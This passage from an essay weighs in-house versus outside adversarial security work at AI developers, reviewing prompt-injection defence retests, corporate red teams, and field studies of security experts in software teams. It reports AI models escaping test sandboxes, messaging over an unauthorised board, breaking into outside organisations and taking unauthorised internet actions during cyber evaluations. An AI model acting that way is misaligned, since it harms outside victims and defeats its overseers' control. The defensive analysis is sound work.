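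Nasr and colleagues advise researchers who propose a defence to spend some time trying to break it by hand, because they are often in the best position to find its weaknesses. Johnston would rather designers took no part in assessing their own product. The retests support Johnston's view, because the designers missed these failures and other people found them. But the retests don't support embedding security experts in engineering teams, because none of those people needed to be on the builders' team.

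### Human and automated attackers

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In 29 scenarios, people and the automated search attacked the same defended model. In every scenario, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%.

This comparison favours the humans, because many people attacked each scenario and the search got a single run. For a company that hires one attacker, the individual results are the relevant ones, but only three people attempted all 29 scenarios, too few for a firm conclusion. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two people did worse than the search.

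In a larger contest, a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models. The researchers found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios, and four of them each came from one participant. The most successful of these worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models.

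If talent is this uneven, a company that hires one attacker may easily hire the wrong one. A contest lets it reach hundreds of attackers and pay those who succeed. The prize pool for this contest was $40,000, roughly a ninth of the lowest salary OpenAI advertises for someone to attack its agent products. But a contest needs a finished system that strangers can safely attack, so it can't replace a colleague who questions the email assistant's design at the first meeting.

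### What a success rate counts

Dziemian and colleagues found attack success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These can't be compared directly with the rates above 90% in the retests, because Dziemian and colleagues divided successes by attempts, whereas Nasr and colleagues counted the scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 800 tries. Even Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

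*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's published figures for the same model, which connect the two measures. In coding tasks, an automated attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rate would be about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The actual rate rises more slowly because some targets are much harder than others. A company should therefore ask how many attempts are behind any success rate, and which targets were compromised.

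### Retests in 2026

In 2026 the newest models did much better against attacks from human contests. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of the attacks reused from Dziemian and colleagues' contest succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Kurakin and colleagues take this as a sign that human attack testing may be near its limit. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because replaying attacks written against older models is another static test.

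Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a stronger adaptive attacker out of 16 cooperating AI agents and gave it up to 320 tries in each of 100 scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model they tested, resisted the first 150 tries in 87% of scenarios and all 320 in 66%. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted all 320 tries in 10% of scenarios, and three leading open-weight models did so in 1%.

The attacking agents in those runs used Gemini 4 Argon. When they used older Gemini models instead, Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 tries in all or nearly all of the scenarios. An adaptive test is therefore limited by the skill of its attacker, whether that attacker is a person or a program. A company with only the older attackers would have run a properly adaptive test, got an almost perfect score, and overestimated how well its model resisted attacks.

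This experiment probably makes the models look weaker than the products built on them, for two reasons. Google's researchers switched off the protections that normally surround Gemini. They also gave the attacker harmless goals, such as recording a health measurement while the user was booking a tutor, which gave the model fewer signs of an attack. They wanted to test whether the model would follow an attacker's instructions at all, and they point out that several harmless steps can combine to cause harm.

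Other retests found smaller gaps between static and adaptive attacks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* describes a 2025 retest by Zhan and colleagues in which all eight defences against prompt injection failed more than half the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports the success rate of the most successful attack on each of several defences, using one small model. The average rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones.

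Sometimes the adaptive attack itself fails. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training models to resist injections, tested its defence with a published attack program. In most configurations, the program never had a success to learn from. The paper states that a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and leaves it out of the results. Johnston's rule about clean reports seemed too strict for human assessors, but it fits this case rather well.

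### Defences that held up

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) hid three secrets in a model's instructions and had an adaptive attacker try to extract them under nine configurations. After 250 attacks, most of the defences had leaked only fragments. Within 3,000 attacks, every defence that relied on the model or on screening its input had leaked the secrets. The exception was a filter in ordinary program code that blocked any reply containing text from the instructions. It leaked nothing in three runs of 5,000 attacks each.

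That perfect score was almost guaranteed, because the filter searched replies for the secret text and the researchers measured leaks with the same kind of search. If the model had encoded a secret, both the filter and the scoring would have missed it, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. Most of them also work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing. Their result is better evidence for keeping secrets out of a model's instructions than for using the filter.

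A more promising group of defences limits what the model can do if a stranger's text fools it. One is the two-part email assistant, in which the part that reads strangers' mail can't send any. CaMeL, a more elaborate version, fixes the steps of a task from the user's request before the model reads any untrusted text. Another system, Progent, checks each action against rules that permit only what the task needs.

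Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their retest because attacks on them were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that such designs suit only some tasks. If the user tells the email assistant to do whatever her accountant's latest message asks, the assistant can't decide its steps before reading the message.

Defences reduce an AI system's usefulness by very different amounts in different tests. CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, against 84% for an undefended system. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which used newly written attack cases, CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 17.5% to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of the tasks. A rival defence, PromptArmor, let through 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of the tasks. *AgentDyn* (2026) found that defended agents lost much of their usefulness when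 tasks became more realistic.

Narisetty and colleagues ran one of the few adaptive tests in this group. Without a defence, attacks on a small open model succeeded 25.8% of the time. With the Progent defence, the old attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and an adaptive attack 2.6%. The adaptive attack was probably weak, since it did worse than the old ones and was a single handwritten template. Narisetty and colleagues claim only that the result is consistent with the idea that rules outside the model are harder to beat.

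So the defences with the best prospects are also the ones that strong attackers have tested least.

### What Microsoft's and Google's teams report

The retests cover defences in isolation, whereas red teams at large companies attack whole products. Microsoft formed its AI red team in 2018 from existing security red teams. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that the team had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. The team first tested for conventional security flaws and attacked older kinds of model, and later began testing for harmful content as well. It calls in specialists for subjects it can't judge itself, such as medicine.

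Microsoft's red team only finds problems and leaves the product teams to fix them. For the Phi-3 language models, testers and developers went through several rounds of attack and repair, which is closer to embedding testers in the engineering team than a single final review is.

One of the five cases that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe involved a flaw in conventional software rather than in a model. An AI service for processing video used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program, and an attacker could have uploaded a file to gain access to the service's internal resources. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access. The isolation is more valuable than the update because it also limits the damage from future flaws in FFmpeg. An automated scanner for outdated components could probably have prompted the update.

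In another operation, the team tricked a model into revealing which internal functions it could use, then into writing a script that ran them, and obtained private user data. A tester examining only the model might have recorded a few odd answers, and one examining only the software might never have reached the functions.

Google has a dedicated AI red team alongside its traditional one. In *How Google Does It* (2026), Fabian and Rosenblatt explain that the two teams work together on attacks that need the skills of both. For example, the traditional team may break into an internal system so the AI specialists can reach the equipment they want to attack. They also write that the vast majority of AI-related security issues appear only once a model is part of a product and can act or see sensitive information. After an exercise, the attackers compare their log with what the defenders noticed.

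*5 lessons from red teaming AI applications* (Daniels and Muneer, 2026) describes how Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, attacked a bank's chatbot before launch. The testers took control of the database server through an exposed interface, which is a conventional flaw. They could also alter the record of the conversation, and the model acted on the false record by making account changes that nobody had authorised. Mandiant recommends a cryptographic signature on the record, and program code that discards any system-level message arriving from the user's side. Both measures stop the attack, although the model would still be likely to act on a false record if it received one.

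The companies wrote these accounts themselves and chose which cases to include, and Mandiant sells the service it describes. Neither Microsoft nor Google gives a rate of missed flaws or compares its red team with developers who had the same time. Both also say little about when a product first reaches the red team, which strongly affects whether the team can change a design. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) warned in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every AI risk verges on "security theater". Microsoft's team at least avoids that, since it says its work makes attacks harder and is never finished.

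### Which expertise counts

Most of the people who broke the 12 defences are machine-learning researchers, which suggests that an AI developer should hire more machine-learning researchers to attack its systems. Some habits from conventional security mislead people about models. Fabian and Rosenblatt say one of their most counterintuitive lessons is that attacking AI is closer to manipulating people than to using the reproducible exploits of traditional security.

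A conventional tester might try an attack five times, see it fail each time, and record the product as safe. If the attack works 4.7% of the time, which is Anthropic's figure for a single attempt, all five tries will fail about 79% of the time. Someone trained in machine learning would be more likely to run the attack several hundred times and report how often it works.

Conventional security fixes can mislead too. SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form ends up as a command to a database. Programmers largely solved it by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never reads one as the other. An experienced security engineer will naturally want the same fix for the email assistant, but Narisetty and colleagues explain that English lacks the grammar that separates commands from data in a database language. The model has also learned to follow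 instructions wherever they appear. Pope's claim that security thinking transfers poorly to machine learning is therefore right about this fix.

It is much less accurate about what to do next. CaMeL and Progent rest on two ideas from 1970s computer security: limiting each program to the permissions it needs, and checking every action at a point the attacker can't influence. The repairs to the video service and the recommendations for the bank's chatbot were also conventional. Machine-learning researchers have been very good at showing that models can't protect themselves, but the most promising responses come largely from computer security.

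Finding the flaws may not need deep knowledge of models either. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple handmade attacks often work as well as mathematical ones, and Fabian and Rosenblatt consider an attacker's mindset the most important asset. Both accounts come from red-team staff, who have a stake in this conclusion. Nasr and colleagues, who have no such stake, also conclude that testing these defences is more like computer security, where experts write attacks by hand for each target, than like the automated attacks on image classifiers.

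Neither Microsoft nor Google has published a count of how many flaws came from the model and how many from the software around it. Even a count would partly depend on who did the testing, because machine-learning researchers mostly test models and find model weaknesses, while security testers examine products and find exposed interfaces. To learn which group an AI developer needs more, someone would need to give both groups the same product and the same few weeks to test it.

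Until then, the choice should probably depend on what the developer can change. A team that builds the email assistant on a rented model can't retrain it, so almost all of its possible fixes are changes to permissions, interfaces or design. It should look for a conventional attacker willing to learn to measure failure rates. A company that trains its own models can also change how they respond to a stranger's instructions. It needs machine-learning researchers to tell whether new training has made a model more robust or only taught it to recognise earlier attacks.

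## Security incidents at AI developers in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft, Google and Mandiant could choose which attacks to write about, but a company has less choice once its models have broken into someone else's systems. Incident reports therefore include failures that nobody would have picked as an example. At best, these case reports show which assumption failed, who had checked it, whether anyone was assigned to think like an attacker, and what the company changed afterwards. They can't show how often such failures happen or whether companies with embedded experts have fewer of them.

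### A stolen key and a hidden recorder

Some incidents would be familiar to any software company. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes two at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. In March 2026, attackers stole a key and used it to run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an access point that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its investment in security.

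These failures are weak evidence that developers need an embedded expert. An automated scan of an organisation's own public addresses can find an exposed access point, and a spending limit on each key caps how much a thief can use.

In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer whom the Justice Department charged with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that some former employees weren't surprised. Staff had argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could fairly easily obtain sensitive information about the company's technology. For example, anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects.

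The article relies on five unnamed sources. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions show its security programme is working.

If the five are right, OpenAI already had people who could anticipate an attacker. Some of those who took their concerns to senior leaders and the board concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. An adversarial security expert might have argued the point better, but to the same managers. An expert on a product team would also have had no reason to search a conference room, because dealing with insiders who carry recorders is a job for a central security department, however many experts work beside the developers.

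### OpenAI's tested sandbox

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

Such an environment is called a sandbox. OpenAI had tested and validated this one, according to its post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), so the failure wasn't simply due to a lack of testing. OpenAI doesn't say there who did the testing, or whether the testers had treated the model inside as an opponent. This matters because a sandbox can be good at containing a program that crashes or malfunctions by accident, but much worse at containing one that searches for a way out. The models in this evaluation had been told to break into software, and some of them worked together on it for days.

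OpenAI had also left off several safeguards that it uses on its public products. This was partly deliberate, because the evaluation was meant to measure what the models could do. But OpenAI also didn't run its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning on these evaluations, though that monitoring already covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation using what it had learned from the incident.

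Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders who handled it didn't realise what the messages meant. The security team dealt with the faults it could see, and the evaluations started again.

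An adversarial practitioner on the team might have made a difference in May, because an attacker who saw two supposedly isolated programs exchanging messages would first ask what else they could reach. However, the people who saw the exchange in May apparently had enough information to raise an alarm, and the warning didn't reach the people who needed it. A practitioner's report would not have helped if it had stopped at the same point.

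OpenAI's response deals mostly with this second problem. The company is writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. Whoever receives one of the most severe alerts is expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under this rule, a severe alert that nobody can explain should stop the run, whereas in early July the evaluations resumed although nobody had understood the warning signs.

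### Irregular's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search records of 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations from tests that were supposed to be offline. The security firm Irregular had built the test environments. OpenAI and Meta each disclosed a similar incident in an Irregular test, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*.

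Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did. It attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says that neither company knew about the open connection until July. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* says that the usual agreements about targets, limits and stop conditions are all based on the assumption that a test environment behaves the way both parties think it does, and that this assumption failed.

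Reviewing the test records would probably not have revealed the problem. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, someone who read 500 randomly chosen records in full would have had less than a 5% chance of finding one. But trying to open a public website from one of the test machines would have revealed the fault in about a minute.

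Checking that a test machine can't reach the internet takes hardly any skill. Either company could have put this on a checklist to complete before each test, and Anthropic now asks its outside testers to verify the isolation every time. In the code-review experiment, checklists didn't help reviewers find flaws, partly because some reviewers didn't know enough to use them. The internet check is a much easier item because a program can answer it with a yes or no.

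Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its engineers picked a fictional company name for one scenario, and that the name turned out to match a real website. The engineers normally check for this, but the site wasn't widely known and their first review missed it.

Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that Irregular gives three accounts of the match: a human oversight, an obscure site that was hard to find, and the general risk that someone registers a name after the test is written. Irregular plans to recheck names continuously, which would directly address only the last of these. Anthropic's three incidents had the open connection as their common cause, and even a perfect check of names would not have prevented two of them, because in those the models reached organisations whose names had nothing to do with the exercise.

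It's also unclear how much was affected. Irregular says the problem came from a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic says its three incidents involved three different ones. According to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026), Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that the firm fixed this the same day. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident at the same partner, from January 2026. So even if Irregular fixed the fault within a day of hearing about it, some of its tests had been open to the internet about six months earlier.

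Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident. Its staff found the records of it in August, while gathering material for METR to review. They then widened the search to about 481 million records, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. The August discovery suggests that an outside review can be useful before it begins, because the company has to work out what to hand over.

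### Why a firm of experts missed it

Irregular left a connection open even though it tests models for the leading AI companies and Lahav helped to compile the list of 38 ways to attack an AI developer. This suggests that employing people who think like attackers is not enough to prevent this kind of failure. Justin Elze of the consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that this "seems like a problem you would have solved before offering your testing services".

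Irregular's staff used threat modelling to decide what to simulate, which led them to a scenario in which a malicious employee steals data from a medium-sized company. Irregular describes no threat model of the test environment itself, where the attacker would be the AI model being tested and the victim could be anyone on the internet. The firm also typically has 48 to 72 hours to deliver results, which leaves little time to question the test setup.

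One of Irregular's remedies is a dedicated internal team to challenge its own assumptions about security, containment and control of the models. This suggests that nobody previously had that as their main job. If so, Irregular had plenty of people skilled at attacking systems, but they all worked on other people's systems.

I find this plausible but a little too convenient, because people can always credit experts for the flaws they find and blame any they miss on their having been given the wrong job. A simpler explanation is that security specialists forget to check settings about as often as other busy people do. Both explanations support having a program check the connection before every run to catch this flaw. They differ on whether a new internal team will find the next one, and Irregular has not yet published anything that would settle that. Woodward complained that its post gave no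 dates, no named owners for the corrective measures and no criteria for outsiders to verify an improvement.

In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own cybersecurity tests. Such incidents are harder to prevent with a checklist. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so a check of the connection would have found nothing wrong. Prevention required someone to ask in advance what a model trained to persist might do with that access, which is much closer to the work of an adversarial security expert. The incidents occurred even though the institute has many people who study this question. It published their number, nature and timing, said it had found no harm, and committed to an independent review.

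### Safeguards that didn't cover the tests

Anthropic's largest shift of staff to security came before its July disclosure. In early April its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, because it judged that exposure was growing faster than protection. Anthropic reassigned roughly 150 product engineers to the effort, moved some researchers from training models to safeguards and security, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

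The results included fewer accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, and computing clusters that block all outgoing traffic by default. These are mostly safe defaults, and ordinary engineers could presumably do much of the work once someone decided what was needed.

But the effort missed evaluations, and Anthropic says it especially missed third-party ones. The four incidents would probably not have happened if Irregular's environment had blocked outgoing traffic by default, as Anthropic's own clusters did. Similarly, OpenAI had working monitoring but hadn't applied it to the evaluation that went wrong.

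Anthropic's explanation is that a test range full of fictional companies can look low-risk because nothing inside it is real. Someone who starts by listing what is worth stealing would rank the range low, since it held no model weights or customer data. But the danger was that the model would harm people outside the range who had never heard of the test.

Of these incidents, this one may be the best argument for embedding security experts in engineering teams. Anthropic's central security team includes people who attack systems for a living and had the authority to redirect much of the company, yet it overlooked the vendor's tests. A security expert working alongside the people running evaluations would have encountered those tests every week and might have asked who had checked the connection. This is only a guess, and Irregular's engineers encountered the tests every day, which weakens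 it.

### What the companies changed

| Organisation | Staff | Checks and authority |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 150 product engineers and some researchers reassigned from April, before the July disclosure | Isolation verified before every cyber evaluation; a monitor that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person |
| OpenAI | Staff redirected to security, safety and alignment after July | Rules on who can stop a run or approve a restart; severe alerts pause the activity unless staff can explain them |
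| Irregular | A new internal team to challenge the firm's assumptions | Scenarios and names rechecked before each run; more manual review |
| METR | More investment in security | Not specified |

The Indian Express reports, citing one unnamed person, that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior OpenAI executive who oversees product development, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to its security infrastructure in August. OpenAI's own post does not include this figure. If this is true, OpenAI has committed far more than it would by hiring a few adversarial security experts, and it has put security work under someone who can delay a product. The weapon programmes with long lists of known flaws often had no such person.

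In their accounts of these incidents, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI announced plans to place adversarial security experts in its product or research teams. Both mainly reassigned existing engineers, tightened defaults and extended monitoring. This is weak evidence of what the companies think they need, because a company in a hurry can reassign 150 engineers in a week, while hiring one good adversarial expert may take months and the candidates have other offers.

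People will also need to take the new monitors' warnings seriously. Anthropic acknowledges that during an earlier clean-up of its training environments, reviewers sometimes dismissed the automated system's warnings as false positives and left flawed environments in use too long. It now requires a stronger reason to dismiss a warning. Operators in the Pentagon's tests had the same problem with an alarm that was always red. Irregular expects it to recur in hacking exercises, where nearly everything a model does looks suspicious.

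OpenAI has continued to extend its monitoring since the July incident, which showed that isolated environments alone couldn't contain its most capable models. On November 18, it said it now monitors its models in most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

### The attacker a company has to withstand

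Whether any of this is enough depends on who is attacking. RAND defines its five security levels by the attacker each one can stop, not by the number of staff. Level 2 stops most opportunistic criminals, level 4 stops most attacks by states that make a moderate effort, and level 5 is needed against China.

Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team, discussed these levels in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. He guessed that most AI companies were then between levels 2 and 3. Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-time people in 2022 to a few dozen by the time of the talk, but this apparently hadn't brought the company near level 5, which RAND's researchers thought might need up to five years of research. Ladish roughly guessed that reaching level 5 would cost about a third of an AI company's budget.

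His figures are old, and the size of a company's security team doesn't show its level. Because the standard is based on attackers, a company that claims level 4 is claiming that an attack by a moderately determined state would fail. A product engineer with a checklist can't test that claim, so the company needs somebody who can attack roughly as such a state would. That person could work for an outside firm, though, so the levels alone don't justify putting them on a product team.

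### Outside assessors with desks inside

Since October, AI companies have been trying out giving outside testers some of the access that employees have. Anthropic has given six employees of the evaluator METR company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions for things such as customer data.

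This could solve part of the problem with Johnston's advice, which asks for outsiders and also for people who spend a long time with the system. The METR staff can see what employees see, but they don't work for Anthropic. It is too early to tell whether they will come to share Anthropic's assumptions after a year in its offices.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that it and five other companies signed in September. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. For example, Apollo is sending six people for four months, but they can't publish what employees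 tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, they can say that it refused.

These assessors mostly won't do the work of adversarial security practitioners. OpenAI's first assessments concern the models' alignment and the safeguards on them during training and internal use. Apollo will examine whether a model could secretly work against its developers and whether anyone would notice. Those questions would have been very useful to ask about the Hugging Face evaluation in May. Apollo's assignment does not cover an exposed access point, an engineer with a recorder, or an email assistant that follows strangers' instructions.

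## Field studies of security experts inside development teams

AI companies have barely begun to embed outside assessors in their offices, but researchers have followed development teams at ordinary software companies for months, both while a security expert worked with them and after the expert had left. These studies have no comparison groups and don't cover teams that build AI models. But unlike the experiments and attack tests, they examine what developers do with an expert's advice when they also have features to deliver.

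### How few changes an expert sees

Most developers seem to work without a security expert checking their code. For *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed 182 code reviewers, most of them developers. Only 21 (12%) said that security experts review their changes, although 85 (47%) said their company or project had a dedicated security team. Even if all 21 were among those 85, about three-quarters of the people with a security team released changes that no security expert had reviewed. Braz and Bacchelli recruited participants through forums, social media and personal contacts, so 12% is only a rough estimate for the industry.

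One interviewee with 13 years of experience said their company didn't have enough real experts to check every change, and thought it more practical to give the security team a prototype and let it look for possible attacks. This is probably a good way to use scarce experts, because they can examine the design while it can still change.

Developers don't appear to make up for the missing experts. Asked what they focus on in a review, nine of the 182 developers surveyed mentioned security. After vulnerabilities came up in the survey, 111 said they always consider security, though some probably gave the answer they thought they should give.

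Seven of the ten developers whom Braz and Bacchelli interviewed assumed that another team, or another part of the system, took care of security. One of the seven was the only interviewee with a security background, who didn't worry much about security in reviews because they assumed something else in the system had already dealt with it. This is a single case, but it suggests that a company can employ someone who knows about security and get little benefit if that person's job is to review features.

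### A team after its outside testers left

A company that doesn't want a permanent expert could pay outsiders to attack its product and then teach its developers what they found. A major software vendor did this for the team behind a web dashboard of business figures. In *Penetration Tests a Turning Point in Security Practices?* (2016), Türpe, Kocksch and Poller followed the team, which had 37 members on three continents, for a year.

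The consultants spent two months attacking the product and reading its code. They reported 56 vulnerabilities, 24 of them critical, as tickets in the system the developers already used to track their work. A month after handing over the results, they ran a three-day workshop in which 23 of the developers practised hacking.

Before the workshop, the team had fixed only about two of the 56 flaws (4%). It fixed about 77% in the following two months, and almost all of them eventually. Türpe and colleagues can't tell whether the workshop or the release schedule caused the progress. Eight of the 12 people who answered a questionnaire hadn't looked at the results before the workshop, so delivering a list of critical flaws was not enough to get the team's attention.

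The team's habits barely changed, though. Six to ten months after the workshop, the researchers interviewed 14 team members, who said they were more aware of security but couldn't name any specific change in how they worked. They also couldn't name anyone responsible for the product's security. One of the seven groups within the team had added a few general reminders to its checklist, such as to consider whether a feature might introduce new vulnerabilities.

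The managers expected each group to handle security and thought training would be enough. But they gave the developers no extra time for security work, and features that customers could see came first. One developer said that if the team skipped security work, "nobody would notice".

*Can security become a routine?* (Poller, Kocksch and colleagues, 2017) appears to be a later account of the same team. It found that people acknowledged an unmet need for change but defended the structure that prevented it, so more awareness would have done little good. The team dealt with vulnerabilities as part of its routine for stabilising the product, and continued to build features as before.

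During the workshop, the consultant spoke up for security and told developers what they needed to do about it. Nobody took over this role when he left. He also taught the developers much more about breaking software than about designing it to resist the same attacks, which is what Ranum and Yudkowsky complained about.

### A team whose expert stayed

Another company had an engineer on the team who could take that role. *An Analysis of the Role of Situated Learning* (Tuladhar, Lende and colleagues, 2021) describes a doctoral student's eight months there, working three days a week as a software engineer and taking notes. The team had five software engineers and was responsible for two security-related products. One of the five had significant training in security and had been on the team for more than a year and a half. About two months before the student arrived, management had told the team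 to make security part of its development process.

At first, the team didn't change how it worked, even though it had a security-trained engineer, support from management and requirements from two standard security frameworks. The engineer and one colleague worked through the requirements alone, outside the team's normal plan, which people called "burning cycles". The engineer complained that this took a lot of effort and that nobody did anything with the results.

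In the third month he began to write threat models for the two products. He showed the first to the other engineers, who started discussing how the parts of the product communicate. He then arranged meetings to score the security flaws that people had found.

The team already estimated how much work a task would take by having each engineer privately pick a number. Engineers whose numbers were far apart explained their reasons, and everyone picked again until they agreed. The security-trained engineer used the same method to score risk. The scores followed DREAD, a scheme that covers the damage a flaw could do, how reliably and easily an attacker could exploit it, how many users it affects and how easy it is to discover.

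In the first meeting, two engineers tended to give lower scores than the others. After a couple of rounds, one engineer tried to move on by accepting everyone else's number. The lead engineer told him to defend his score or explain why he had changed his mind.

The developers in the puzzle experiments didn't seem to sense the hidden flaws. These meetings are a promising way to uncover such blind spots, because an engineer who thought a flaw was harmless had to say why, and a colleague could then point out the wrong assumption. On the email assistant's team, a developer might give hidden instructions a low score "because the user has to log in", and a colleague could reply that the attacker doesn't need to log in.

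During the eight months, the team recorded 15 security problems beyond the work on the two frameworks. They included reused encryption keys, badly handled passwords and flaws that could let an attacker run commands. Other engineers began to check user input without being told to, and one advised another team to update a framework because that team's application might have vulnerabilities.

### Why the other engineers listened

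The security-trained engineer had reported some of these flaws before, but his colleagues had shown no interest. He said he hadn't been able to spend time on proofs of concept, small working attacks that demonstrate a flaw. During the study, he and the student built several, and Tuladhar and colleagues write that these helped drive the discussions. A respondent to Braz and Bacchelli's survey also found it hard to convince colleagues of a vulnerability without a demonstration.

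An ability to attack systems may therefore be as useful for persuading developers as for finding flaws. Many developers can point out that a form should check its input, but it takes more skill to take over the server through that form while the lead engineer watches. But the company had also begun to push for security, and the scoring meetings started at about the same time, so the demonstrations may have been only part of what persuaded the developers.

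His position mattered too. Management had put him on a "virtual" security team with one engineer from each product team, and his colleagues became more receptive once they saw the advice as part of his job. One of them joked that he was now "the security police". Such a role may cause resentment, and the practitioners whom Schoenmakers and colleagues interviewed reported tension at work, but it also let everyone know who would object to an unsafe change.

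He learned from the other engineers as well. Even after a year and a half, he didn't know every detail of how the products worked, and his solutions didn't always fit. For example, the team found a private key on a server that anyone could reach over the internet. Some engineers initially replied that the company didn't advertise the server to the public. The key was left over from an old installation method that staff still used to set up test systems. The security-trained engineer worked with the lead engineers and the network engineers to move the installation files to an internal server.

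An outside tester could probably have found that key in a few days. But removing it safely required people who knew why it was there, and following a tester's advice to delete the files would have broken the team's own test systems. So embedding a security expert in the team may help more with designing the fix than with finding the flaw.

### A design that changed before release

The clearest benefit of involving security experts early in these studies came in the design of one feature. An important customer wanted to use the product in an unusual way that required access to settings the application normally hid. The engineers had assumed that only the support team's administrator account would use the feature, so they hadn't considered the security risks.

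The security-trained engineer pointed out that an attacker might use the feature to run commands and gain extra privileges. In the discussion that followed, the engineers found that they had also overestimated how much access the feature needed. They shelved the design and arranged another meeting to work out a safer alternative.

An older feature of the same product shows what could have happened if they had released it. Customers used the older feature to write rules, but it also gave attackers a way to inject commands. The team had tried to remove it and had built a replacement, but customers didn't want to convert all their rules. One engineer predicted that a customer would tell the team to fix the security problem "without taking away my features".

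Comparing the two features shows how a fix can become harder after release, even when everybody accepts that the flaw is real. The engineers could drop the new design after one discussion, but they needed the customers' cooperation to drop the old feature. If the email assistant's users had spent a year relying on a session that both reads strangers' mail and sends messages, they would probably object just as much to losing it. The two features differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't measure how much money early advice saves.

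One shelved design in eight months is a small sample, and a central team that reviewed every design might also have caught the problem. But the reviewer would have needed to see the plan at the right moment and question an assumption about who used the administrator account.

### Whether this was really embedding

The security-trained engineer did security tasks on top of ordinary development work, so he was closer to an unusually well-qualified security champion than to a practitioner whose main job is attacking systems. The study is often the best evidence available for putting an expert on the team, but it supports appointing a strong security champion at least as well.

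The student also influenced the work he was observing. He had a background in security, discovered that the product used the same key pair for every customer in one kind of installation, and helped write the demonstration attacks. Three days a week, the team had two security-trained people among about six engineers, and some of the progress might not have happened without the student.

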